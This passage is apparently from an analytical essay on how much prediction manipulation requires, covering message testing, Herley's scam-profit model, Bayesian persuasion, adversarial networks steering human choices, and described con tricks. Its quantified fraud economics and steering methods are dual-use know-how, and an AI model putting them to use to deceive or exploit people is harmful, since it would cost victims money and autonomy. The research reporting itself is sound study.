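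The calculation assumes that each person's response is independent of the others. If there is a 10% chance that a spam filter will block the entire mailing, the chance of success can't rise above 90%, however many addresses are on the list. A news report warning everyone about the trick would have a similar effect. The calculation also doesn't show who will respond, so it helps someone who wants money from anybody but not someone who needs a particular engineer's password.

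An influencer who can count responses can also compare messages. Suppose one message really has a hit rate *p*₁ of 4% and another a hit rate *p*₂ of 3%, but nobody knows this yet. The standard formula for the number of people who should receive each message is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the risk of declaring a difference when the messages are equally good. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual responses vary. The result is 7.84 × 0.0675 / 0.0001, or about 5,300 people per message.

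This formula has no term for the brain's complexity. Whatever makes people unpredictable, whether chaos, hidden goals or quantum noise, affects the answer only through the two hit rates. Someone could run the test with a mailing list of 10,600 addresses and analyse the results in a spreadsheet.

A persuader may not need such strong evidence. Someone who sends each message to only 1,000 people and keeps whichever gets more responses will choose the better one almost 90% of the time. Smaller differences take more people to detect, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Distinguishing a 3.5% response rate from 3% at the original standard takes nearly 20,000 people per message. The test can also only rank messages that somebody has thought of, so if they are all bad, the persuader will only find the least bad one.

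Political campaigns in the United States use this method. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments in which 51 campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people during 2018 and 2020. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes, the paper concludes that it is difficult to predict which advertisements will persuade, and that experiments help campaigns find them. The benefits go mainly to campaigns with enough money to show the best advertisements to many people.

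Experience seems to be a poor substitute for testing. *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, by Grow Progress, quotes a paper by Broockman, Kalla, Caballero and Easton which found that political professionals and ordinary people both did "barely better than chance" at predicting how persuasive messages would be. Grow Progress sells message testing, so it has an interest in this finding, but the research was done by academics. If the finding is right, professional persuaders mostly can't predict even the average effect of a message, let alone how individuals will respond, but they can still improve their results by running experiments.

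### Letting the victims select themselves

Sending an email to a million people costs almost nothing, but replying to the people who answer takes time. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this difference to explain why some fraudsters tell implausible stories. Of the scam emails he examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and a further 34% named another West African country, even though the scam is so well known that a search engine suggested "Nigerian scam" as a completion for "Nigeria".

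In his model, a fraction *d* of a population of *N* people are viable targets, who would eventually send money. The fraudster makes a net gain *G* from each viable target he pursues and loses *C*, mostly in wasted time, on each person who drops out. If he pursues a share *v* of the viable targets and a share *w* of everyone else, his expected profit is

*N* × [*d v G* − (1 − *d*) *w C*]

Pursuing everybody (setting *v* and *w* to 1) is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If 1% of people are viable, the gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Herley suggests that perhaps one person in 10,000 or fewer would fall for the Nigerian scam, so the fraudster has to avoid almost everyone else.

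A fraudster can't see who is gullible, but he can write an email that puts off the people who aren't. In an invented example, a million people receive an email and 100 of them are viable targets. The fraudster could send either a plausible version or an absurd one.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from viable targets | 80 | 50 |
| Replies from other people | 9,920 | 450 |
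| Gain from viable targets, at $2,000 each | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the other replies, at $20 each | $198,400 | $9,000 |
| Result | $38,400 loss | $91,000 profit |

The absurd email finds fewer victims but makes money, because it saves the fraudster from thousands of conversations that lead nowhere. He would benefit from an accurate forecast of each recipient's gullibility, and the recipients give him a rough one by deciding whether to reply.

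The result depends on the cost of conversation. If software could handle each unproductive reply for $1 instead of $20, the plausible email would make about $150,000 and the absurd one just under $100,000. The fraudster would then earn more by deceiving as many people as possible.

No one has tested the model directly. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails people send but had no data on which of them succeed. Perhaps inexperienced fraudsters send most of the Nigerian emails because the format is familiar and takes little effort, and earn little from them, while a smaller number of better stories bring in more money. If so, the model doesn't explain the Nigerian emails, but it still shows that self-selection can replace prediction when follow-up takes a lot of work.

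Much of Herley's paper is about how many potential victims escape. He considers an attacker who can observe some signs of gullibility and, when comparing one viable and one non-viable person, identifies the viable one 90% of the time. Suppose the gain from a success is nine times the cost of a failure. If 10% of the population is viable, the attacker makes the most money by pursuing about 82% of the viable people. If only 1% is viable, he makes the most by pursuing just 34% of them, since the rest are too hard to distinguish from everyone else. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of almost 24.

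Splitting those viable people into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different trick, reduces the number of victims by another factor of 17. People are therefore safer when their weaknesses differ. A cognitive bias that most people share puts them at greater risk, because one trick can then work on much of the population.

### Influencing a rational person

Fraud works on people who make mistakes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone can also influence a perfectly rational person who understands exactly what the influencer is doing. In the model, a sender chooses what information to produce, and a receiver updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule and then makes the best decision they can.

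Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without more evidence, she would acquit everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. If the prosecutor ran an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30%.

The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less accurate investigation. The law requires him to report the full result honestly, but he can decide which tests to run and which witnesses to call. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees such a result, she knows there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty. Conviction is then as good a choice as acquittal, and in the model she convicts when the two are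 tied. (In practice, he could break the tie by making the investigation very slightly more accurate.) She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge gains nothing from the evidence. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, so she is still right in 70. The prosecutor needed to know only her initial belief and how sure she has to be to convict. He didn't have to predict how she would respond to every possible piece of evidence.

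Bayes' rule does limit him, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average to her original belief. Here she is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, which gives an average of 30%. The prosecutor gains because her decision switches from acquittal to conviction at 50%. If she set each sentence in proportion to her belief in the defendant's guilt, the average sentence would be the same whatever he did.

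The model assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation and can't hide or distort what it finds. Fraudsters don't fit this description, because they lie and choose what to say in ways their victims don't know. The model better describes a company that decides which studies to fund and then has to publish all of them.

The calculation becomes harder when the receiver has many options. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) gives the example of a financial adviser who knows more than an investor about a list of stocks, and whose interests differ from the investor's. The adviser has to decide in advance what to recommend in every possible situation. With 20 stocks that can each be one of three types, there are 3²⁰ situations, or about 3.5 billion.

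Dughmi and Xu proved that when the options are independent but have different distributions of payoffs, calculating the best possible policy's overall value to the adviser is #P-hard. This makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem, which computer scientists think is usually much harder than finding one. The proof doesn't rule out a shortcut that produces the right recommendation each time without calculating that value.

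Near-optimal persuasion is much easier to compute. Dughmi and Xu describe a method in which the adviser mixes the actual situation with a large sample of others that could have occurred. The adviser finds the best policy for that sample alone, using a standard optimisation technique called linear programming, and then gives the advice that this policy recommends for the actual situation. The adviser's payoff is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible, and investors who follow the advice lose at most ε on average compared with their best alternative. The computing time is polynomial in the number of options and in 1/ε, so it doesn't grow exponentially as more stocks are added.

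But polynomial time can still be a long time. For *n* options, the proof uses a sample of (256*n*²/ε⁴) ln(4*n*/ε) situations. With ten options, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a margin ε of 0.1, that is about 1.5 billion situations. A sample of this size is enough, but a much smaller one might work in practice.

If all the options have the same distribution of payoffs, the adviser can find the best policy efficiently. The adviser can also use a very simple policy that labels each option "high" or "low" without considering the others. When payoffs are never negative, this simple policy gives the adviser at least 63% of the best possible result.

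The general method depends on the receiver accepting advice slightly worse than their best option. Dughmi and Xu proved that without this tolerance, no fixed sample size can guarantee a near-optimal result. Receivers who are less than perfectly rational can also make persuasion harder. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) considers people who may choose any option close enough to the best. In one of its examples, with two options and three possible situations, policies that only recommend an option achieve at most half of what a more complicated policy could.

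The results so far assume that the sender knows the receiver's initial beliefs and preferences. Real persuaders often don't, but repeated attempts can make up for this. *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (2021) gives a method for a sender who doesn't know how likely each situation is. Over *T* rounds, the sender's total shortfall compared with the best policy grows only slightly faster than √*T*, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce the average shortfall per round almost tenfold. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi and Castiglioni, 2024) gives a method for a sender who knows neither the probabilities nor the receiver's preferences. The average shortfall still tends towards zero, although the sender learns only from what the receiver does.

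Learning can itself be intractable when receivers differ. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) studies a sender who meets a different type of receiver each round without knowing which type it is. Some of its methods learn in few rounds but may need exponential computing time in each one. In *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022), the sender avoids such problems by publishing a menu with one policy for each type of receiver and asking receivers to report their type. The absurd scam email works similarly, because its targets also reveal something the persuader would have struggled to work out.

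Persuading several people at once can be harder still. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) proves that, for some goals, no efficient method can learn to persuade a group even approximately well, unless a widely held belief about NP problems is false. These include goals where each additional person who complies adds more than the last. A plan that succeeds only if everybody complies is an extreme example, but the proof is about the class of goals as a whole and doesn't show that this one is hard.

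### Named targets and the cost of failure

The reply to the unpredictability objection holds only when the manipulator has many targets or many attempts, can see what works, and loses little by failing. A plan that depends on particular people may meet none of these conditions. Suppose it needs 20 named people to comply one after another, and each complies independently with probability *p*. The whole plan then succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. If *p* is 90%, which would be an extraordinary hit rate for a fraudster, the plan succeeds about 12% of the time. If *p* is 70%, it succeeds about 0.08% of the time, or once in 1,250 attempts. For an even chance of success, *p* must be nearly 97%.

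If the planner can approach each person up to three times, and each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, the chance of persuading each person rises to 97.3%, and the whole 20-person plan succeeds about 58% of the time. But someone who refuses may become suspicious. If half of all refusals lead to an alarm that ends the plan, its chance of success falls to about 2%. The planner might do better by looking for substitutes, since persuading any 20 employees of a large company is far easier than persuading 20 particular ones.

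Failures can be too expensive even when nobody raises the alarm. Herley considers an attacker who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. There is a 36.8% chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail, in which case the attacker has spent $20,000 and still can't tell whether the method is bad or they were just unlucky. An attacker with a small budget may therefore have to give up a method that would eventually have been profitable.

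Rare successes also provide little feedback. By the formula for testing messages, distinguishing a hit rate of 0.04% from one of 0.03% takes about 550,000 people per message instead of 5,300. Herley describes a similar problem for an attacker trying to learn which people are viable targets. When victims are rare, he must select targets very accurately to make a profit, but he can learn to do so only by finding many victims. Some outcomes are also hard to observe. An advertiser can count clicks within minutes, but someone who wants to change how people vote next year has to rely on a substitute, such as their survey answers today, and may end up with messages that change only those answers.

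These conditions are mostly missing from the "precise, long-term control" that Heninger and Johnson thought chaos might prevent. A manipulator who has one chance to persuade a particular guard, and will be caught if the guard refuses, can't rely on large numbers. They need either a good understanding of that guard or a method that works on nearly everyone.

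## Laboratory experiments with simple predictive machines

Laboratory games let researchers measure how much a manipulator needs to understand about a person, because the choices are simple and the researchers control everything the player sees. The machines in these experiments stored very little about the people they played. Some only had to beat their opponents at guessing, while others had to change what people chose.

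### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their choices. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If the matching player chooses heads with probability *m* and the opponent chooses heads with probability *q*, the matching player wins with probability

*mq* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*)

When *q* is ½, this equals ½ whatever the value of *m*. Someone who decides each play in this game by tossing a coin therefore can't lose in the long run, even to a superintelligent opponent. But if they choose heads 60% of the time, an opponent who always chooses heads will win 60% of the plays. People who try to choose randomly without a coin tend to fall into patterns, and the program Aaronson wrote to guess people's key presses exploits these patterns.

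In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Laboratories, each built a machine that looked for these patterns. Hagelbarger suggested in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) that computers able to adjust to a changing environment could be useful to telephone companies, whose many customers have changing needs. Shannon described the rules of his simpler machine in a short 1953 memo, which Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes.

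Shannon's machine is designed to match the player's choice. It classifies the current situation by three facts: whether the player won or lost the play before last, whether they then repeated their choice or switched, and whether they won or lost the last play. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. For each one, the machine records whether the player repeated or switched the last two times it occurred. If the player did the same thing both times, the machine predicts they will do it again. Otherwise it chooses at random. The record takes up two bits per situation, or 16 bits in total, which is as much as a computer typically uses to store two letters of text.

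Suppose a player always repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss. The table shows ten plays of a possible game.

| Play | Situation before the play | What the player did in it before | Machine | Player | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | – | Tails (random) | Heads | Player |
| 2 | None yet | – | Heads (random) | Heads | Machine |
| 3 | Won, repeated, lost | – | Heads (random) | Tails | Player |
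| 4 | Lost, switched, won | – | Tails (random) | Tails | Machine |
| 5 | Won, repeated, lost | Switched | Tails (random) | Heads | Player |
| 6 | Lost, switched, won | Repeated | Heads (random) | Heads | Machine |
| 7 | Won, repeated, lost | Switched twice | Tails (predicted) | Tails | Machine |
| 8 | Lost, switched, lost | – | Tails (random) | Heads | Player |
| 9 | Lost, switched, won | Repeated twice | Heads (predicted) | Heads | Machine |
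| 10 | Won, repeated, lost | Switched twice | Tails (predicted) | Tails | Machine |

The machine won three of its seven random guesses and all three of its predictions. A player with this habit can be in only four of the eight situations, and each must occur twice before the machine can make a prediction for it. After at most ten random guesses, including the first two plays, the machine would win every time. Real people are less regular, so its predictions often fail. A player who knows the rules and has a good memory can also work out each prediction and do the opposite.

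Hagelbarger's machine used about twice as many relays (the electrical components that served as its memory). It classified situations by its own wins, losses and switches instead of the player's. In each situation it kept a count, between −3 and +3, of how often repeating would have been right compared with switching. It followed this count if it had won the last two times in that situation, followed it with odds of three to one if it had won only one of them, and chose randomly if it had lost both.

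Engineers connected the two machines through a third that acted as umpire, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) simulated ten matches between them in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*. After 50 plays Hagelbarger's machine was ahead in three matches, but after 100 plays Shannon's led in all ten, by an average of 55.8 to 44.2. One likely reason is that Shannon's simpler machine adapted faster. If Hagelbarger's count stood at +3, his machine needed four contrary plays before the count favoured switching, while Shannon's needed only two to reverse a prediction.

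The machines also have a reputation for beating people. The writer William Poundstone says in a Mother Jones interview, *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat his machine. This claim is anecdotal and gives no count of players or plays. Breazu and colleagues also wrote a predictor that finds the longest earlier sequence of plays matching the most recent ones and predicts that the opponent will continue as before. It beat Shannon's machine by an average of 57.3 to 42.7 over 100 plays. It usually beat people too, but they did not publish those scores because results varied greatly between players and there were too few games for reliable statistics.

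A machine doesn't have to predict people very well to beat them over a long game. If each of its predictions has an independent 55% chance of being right and winning the play, it has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 plays and a 99.9% chance after 1,000.

### Steering people with a fitted model

Matching pennies rewards a machine for predicting people's choices, but a manipulator wants to change them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) applied the same method to three tasks to test whether a rough model of people is also enough to change their choices.

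Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a recurrent neural network to records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. A recurrent network is a program that keeps a running summary of past events and updates it after each new one. The network learned to estimate the probability of each possible next choice from a person's past choices and rewards. It was very small. For each task, they compared versions with 3, 5, 8 and 10 units and kept the size that best predicted data not used in the fitting.

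The researchers then trained a second program, called the adversary, to steer the first network towards a chosen behaviour. The adversary learned by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and gradually favouring those that earned a higher score. It then played against new human participants. In two of the tasks, the first network followed each participant's choices and passed its running summary to the adversary.

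As argued in the previous section, an influencer can avoid modelling people by trying things out on them. Dezfouli and colleagues found this impractical because their adversary needed a great deal of practice and people respond slowly, so they used a network as a substitute for human volunteers. A company with millions of users might not need such a substitute.

#### Choosing between two squares

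In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. A smiling face meant they had earned one cent, and a sad face meant they had earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get the participant to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not simply give the target more rewards.

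The adversary could exploit the fact that participants saw only what their chosen square paid. If it assigned a reward to the other square, the participant never found out, but the reward still counted towards the 25. To see why this works, consider a simple learning rule called Q-learning. A learner using this rule keeps an estimate *V* of each option's value, and after choosing an option updates its estimate to

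*V* + α(*r* − *V*)

where *r* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α sets the speed of learning. If *V* is 0.5 and α is 0.2, a reward raises the estimate to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.4. The estimate for the option that the learner did not choose stays the same. A square can therefore pay as often as its rival and still seem worse, if most of its rewards come when nobody is choosing it.

Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on simulated Q-learners, which chose the target 73.4% of the time. They then fitted the network to existing data from 484 people and trained a new adversary against it. When 157 new participants, recruited online, played against this adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time on average. People with no preference would have chosen it 50% of the time.

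Simulated games against the fitted network suggest how the adversary did this. It began by assigning the target several rewards in a row, then spaced them out to save some for later. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards. If the player switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary learned to assign the other square a reward right after each of these visits, when the player was unlikely to see it.

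In simulation, the network chose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people, so it was not an exact copy of a person. Measured from the 50% baseline, the adversary's effect on people it had never encountered was about three quarters of its effect in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that some of the drop may have come from differences between the people who supplied the original data and those who took part later.

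The adversaries were much less effective against learners unlike those they were trained on. The adversary trained on Q-learners got the network fitted to people to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, and the one trained on human data got Q-learners to choose it only 55.2% of the time. So an adversary could work with an inexact model, as long as the model captured the habits being exploited.

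#### Pressing a key, or not

The second task tested whether people could hold back an automatic response. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary's objective was to cause as many mistakes as possible, and it could change only the order of the shapes.

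Here the adversary received no information about the participant's responses, only the trial number and a count of the shapes shown so far. It had been trained against a network fitted to data from 770 people. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the original data had been more likely to press by mistake. It couldn't put all of them there, because participants would probably have noticed and become more alert.

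The 139 participants who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the shapes in random order. This is 23% more, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors. The comparison group also seems to have been the people whose data Dezfouli and colleagues had used to fit the network, rather than a control group recruited at the same time, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

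#### Building trust and using it up

The third task was a ten-round trust game in which participants played the investor and the adversary played the partner. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could invest any amount. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary then chose how much to return.

If a participant invests *x* units and the partner returns *r*, the participant finishes the round with 20 − *x* + *r* and the partner with 3*x* − *r*. The two earn the same amount when

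*r* = 2*x* − 10

If the participant invests 10 units, the partner receives 30 and has to return 10, which leaves each with 20. If the participant invests fewer than 5 units, the partner earns less than the participant even when returning nothing.

Dezfouli and colleagues collected data from 232 people whose partner returned random amounts, and found that people generally invested more after receiving a larger share back. They fitted a network to this data and trained two adversaries against it, one to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

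The money-maximising adversary began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply. When a participant invested very little in the early rounds, it returned as much as 75% to encourage a larger investment next time. In the last round it returned nothing. It arrived at this strategy because doing so earned more from the simulated investors, not because anyone had programmed it to win people's trust and then abuse it. Against 209 real participants, the adversary earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments.

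The other adversary played against 155 people and produced a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings. It also made large repayments early on, because it needed higher investments to even out the totals. The same rough model could therefore be used to exploit people or to treat them fairly, depending on the adversary's objective.

#### Four-unit models and people who resist

In *Attractor Inversion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, George, Iyer and colleagues examined this kind of steering with networks of only four units. They used the same two types of task, choosing between options and holding back a key press. Cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it, selected the four-unit network in all 25 rounds.

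The network is small enough to show where its preferences settle if the same event keeps happening. George and colleagues examined the case where a choice repeatedly brought no reward. On a log-odds scale, where zero means indifference, the network's preference settled at −0.24 (a probability of about 44%) under ordinary conditions and +1.11 (about 75%) under the adversary. The researchers conclude that the adversary changes a person's general pattern of response to rewards, instead of influencing each choice separately.

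They also report that 36% of the participants resisted the steering, and that these people were close to indifferent at the start. A participant's settled preference beforehand predicted their susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60, so it accounted for about 36% of the variation between people. George and colleagues propose fitting small networks to the activity logs of an online service's users, both to detect manipulation and to identify people at risk, though a manipulator could use the same forecast to choose targets.

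The correlation should be read with some caution. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting preference, errors in measuring that preference will produce a negative correlation even when the preference doesn't predict susceptibility. Someone who scores unusually low by chance will tend to score higher the next time. The study used its four-unit networks to analyse steering, so it doesn't show that an adversary trained on such a small model would succeed with new people.

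### Fitted models compared with simple rules

An influencer could also rely on general psychological principles. A principle describes the direction of an effect, for example that early rewards make an option more attractive, while a quantitative model also estimates its size. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced a competition to test which approach influences choices more effectively. The two-squares task described above comes from this competition. Each participant made 100 choices between two options with 25 rewards each, and research teams submitted methods for scheduling the rewards.

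Some entries used a fixed schedule, which set the timing of every reward in advance. Others could react to the participant's choices. The organisers recruited 3,521 people and assigned each to one entry. As results came in, they assigned more participants to the entries that were doing better.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that the quantitative approach was the most successful. The winning schedule came from CATIE, a model Plonsky had helped to design. CATIE combines several tendencies in human choice: relying on past averages, following trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed both schedules based on Q-learning and those based on psychological intuition.

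But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their entry to the competition, which used a qualitative principle, beat all the others. Both papers can be right because this entry reacted to participants' choices, while the comparison that CATIE won seems to have covered only fixed schedules.

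Shani-Narkiss and colleagues based their program on the idea that people are attracted to regular patterns. It rewarded every second choice of the target during the first 11 trials, then every third, every fourth and eventually every fifth, before rewarding the target more often again. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. The program assigned the other option's rewards mainly to trials when the target was also due to give one, so that someone following the pattern would collect the target's reward and miss the other. It assigned any of the other option's remaining rewards to the final trials.

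Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues had entered two slightly different versions of the program, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%. The first beat the best fixed schedule by 3 to 8 percentage points and the second by 2 to 7 (95% confidence intervals). The best fixed schedule, presumably the one based on CATIE, therefore scored about 65%.

Individual results varied a lot. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly one person in eight would have chosen the target less than half the time.

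The table shows these results alongside those of Dezfouli and colleagues. The participants came from separate groups, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Method | Information about the participant | Share of choices going to the target |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 50% (assumed) |
| Best fixed schedule | None | About 65% (inferred) |
| Pattern-based program | Choices so far | 69.8% |
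| Adversary trained on a fitted network | Choices so far | 70% |

### How much of a model is enough

The best fixed schedule achieved about three quarters of the largest shift in the table, although it was the same for everyone. Its designers may have used a detailed model of how people choose in general, but they needed no information about any particular participant. Reacting to what each participant did seems to have added about 5 percentage points, though the fixed and reactive methods also differed in other ways.

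A hand-written rule did about as well as an adversary trained on a network fitted to hundreds of people. Still, fixed schedules designed with the CATIE model beat those designed by intuition, and a model can reveal strategies that nobody has thought of. But the Q-learning adversary's failure in simulation suggests that a sound general principle can work better than a mathematically precise model that leaves out something important about people.

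None of these methods came close to exact prediction. Even when someone chooses the target 70% of the time, neither the pattern-based program nor the adversary could predict exactly when they would choose the other option. And even if the adversary could forecast every choice and hide all the other square's rewards, a bored or curious participant might keep trying that square.

In some games, a machine can beat people without modelling them. Shannon's *Computers and Automata* describes a machine that plays the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. The machine used a rough rule to judge positions, treating the pieces as positive and negative electric charges and choosing its moves from the resulting electric field. It won about 70% of its games against people when it moved first, which is an advantage in Hex.

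The competition's organisers also did not need a model to find the best entries. They used trial and error, as campaigns do when they test advertisements, and it made no difference whether an entry came from a mathematical model or a guess.

### From button presses to ordinary decisions

In the two-squares task, participants had no reason to prefer either option. Moving someone's choices from 50% to 70% is much easier in that case than persuading them to give up something they value. The cost of being steered was also tiny. In the pattern-based version, people who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time earned an average of 28 cents in rewards, while everyone else averaged 24.6 cents. A participant who suspected a trick had little incentive to work it out, and might have been more careful if their savings had been at stake.

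The adversary also controlled all the feedback participants received, and could use it 100 times in quick succession. Few people who try to influence others have this much control. A gambling app or a social media feed comes closer, because it controls when users get something they like and records what they do next. A stranger who asks for money by email has much less control, because the request has to work within one or two messages and the recipient can check the story with somebody else. The experiments are therefore better evidence about services that people use repeatedly than about single requests.

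Even for such services, a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on nudges, which are changes to the way choices are presented, in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*. They found that a nudge can work very well in some conditions and fail or backfire in others, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that their program might be less effective outside the laboratory. They also argue that 69.8% is a lower bound on what it could achieve, because they chose many of its details arbitrarily and could improve them. This is plausible for the same task, but it is little guide to how well the program would do in a different one.

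Models fitted to ordinary behaviour may also predict badly when an adversary uses them, because the adversary tries to push people into unusual situations where the model has little data. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks partly to reduce this problem. If the method fails, they suggest adding the new results to the data, refitting the network and trying again, and they expect this to work in many cases. This requires new participants, or participants who will put up with repeated attempts.

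The trust game is the closest of these tasks to a real fraud, because the participant decides whether to give money to a partner who may not return it. But it leaves out much of what protects people outside the laboratory. Participants could not ask a friend about the partner, look up its past behaviour or choose a different one, and they were playing for a cent per unit. They could stop investing, however, so the adversary had to keep repaying them for long enough to make stopping seem like a mistake.

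## Evidence from fraud and social engineering

Unlike the participants in the trust game, fraud victims can lose their life savings, and most could have asked a friend for advice or hung up. Fraudsters still take billions of dollars a year from people they have never met. Criminals also use what security engineers call social engineering, tricking people into revealing passwords or letting them into buildings. Records of these crimes are good evidence of what people can achieve with fairly simple methods, but they don't reliably show how often the methods fail.

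### What fraudsters exploit

*Understanding Scam Victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) draws on *The Real Hustle*, a BBC television series that Wilson, a conjuror, helped to research and present. The presenters carried out hundreds of common scams on members of the public, filmed them with hidden cameras and returned the money. Stajano and Wilson concluded that almost all the scams relied on a few general principles, and listed seven.

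Four of the seven have a rough equivalent in a list by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied salespeople undercover for his book *Influence*.

| Principle | What the fraudster relies on | Closest principle in Cialdini's list |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | People absorbed in one thing overlook others | – |
| Social compliance | People rarely question authority | Authority |
| Herd | People relax when others seem to be taking the same risk | Social proof |
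| Dishonesty | People who have done something illegal avoid the police | – |
| Kindness | Most people like to help | Reciprocation (loosely) |
| Need and greed | People find it hard to doubt an offer of something they badly want | – |
| Time | People reason less when they have to hurry | Scarcity |

Reciprocation means returning favours, whereas a kind person may help a stranger who has done nothing for them. Cialdini's principle of commitment and consistency, the tendency to stick to what we have already said or done, has no equivalent among Stajano and Wilson's seven principles. His remaining principle, liking, is that people agree more readily to requests from people they like. Stajano and Wilson explain the role of the attractive woman in many of the scams they describe by distraction and by need and greed.

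In one of these scams, the woman befriends a barman and lets him overhear that her new ring is worth $3,500, although it cost $5 at a market stall. After leaving, she phones to say she has lost the ring and will give $200 to whoever found it. Her accomplice, posing as a customer, claims to have found it and wants a reward. The barman tells him the reward is only $20, haggles, and pays him $50 from his own pocket. He expects to keep the difference, but the woman never comes back.

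The fraudsters knew nothing about this barman's personality. His lie about the reward showed them that the scam would work, and it also gave him a reason not to complain. Stajano and Wilson write that to con someone, "all we need to know is what they want", which is often clear from the situation. In another scam, the presenters opened a fake recruitment agency, where they could assume that everyone who walked in wanted a job. Applicants handed over their bank details and date of birth, and chose a four-digit code to protect this information. Many people use the same code for everything, so it was often the one for their bank card.

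Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that the series was not a controlled experiment. It could show only victims who consented, and television producers have little reason to broadcast scams that fail. The principles are also broad enough to explain almost any successful fraud afterwards, and they provide no estimate of how many people a fraud will deceive. Still, Lea and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2009 from interviews with victims of postal scams and an analysis of fraudulent letters. Stajano and Wilson think the exact list matters less than the fact that a few common patterns account for so many frauds.

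### A business-email fraud

Some frauds require much more information. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a case from March 2025 in which an older person in Missouri, who was about to complete a property purchase, received an email with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The email seemed to come from the title company, the firm handling the sale. The account belonged to a victim of a different scam who was unknowingly working for the criminals. They had told him to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

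Several of the principles help explain why the email worked. A title company has the authority to tell a buyer where to send the money, so the buyer had an ordinary reason to comply. Someone completing a purchase has a lot to think about and usually a deadline, although the FBI doesn't say whether the email mentioned one. Commitment and consistency may also have played a part, because the buyer had already decided to spend the money and the fraudsters only had to change where it went.

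The fraudsters did need to know about the purchase and which company was handling it. Criminals who commit this kind of fraud, known as business email compromise, often get such information by breaking into someone's email account. They learn a great deal about the victim's circumstances this way, but not much about the victim's mind. A fraudster who knows that a large payment is due on Friday can send a routine message at the right moment, and most careful people would struggle to tell it from a real one.

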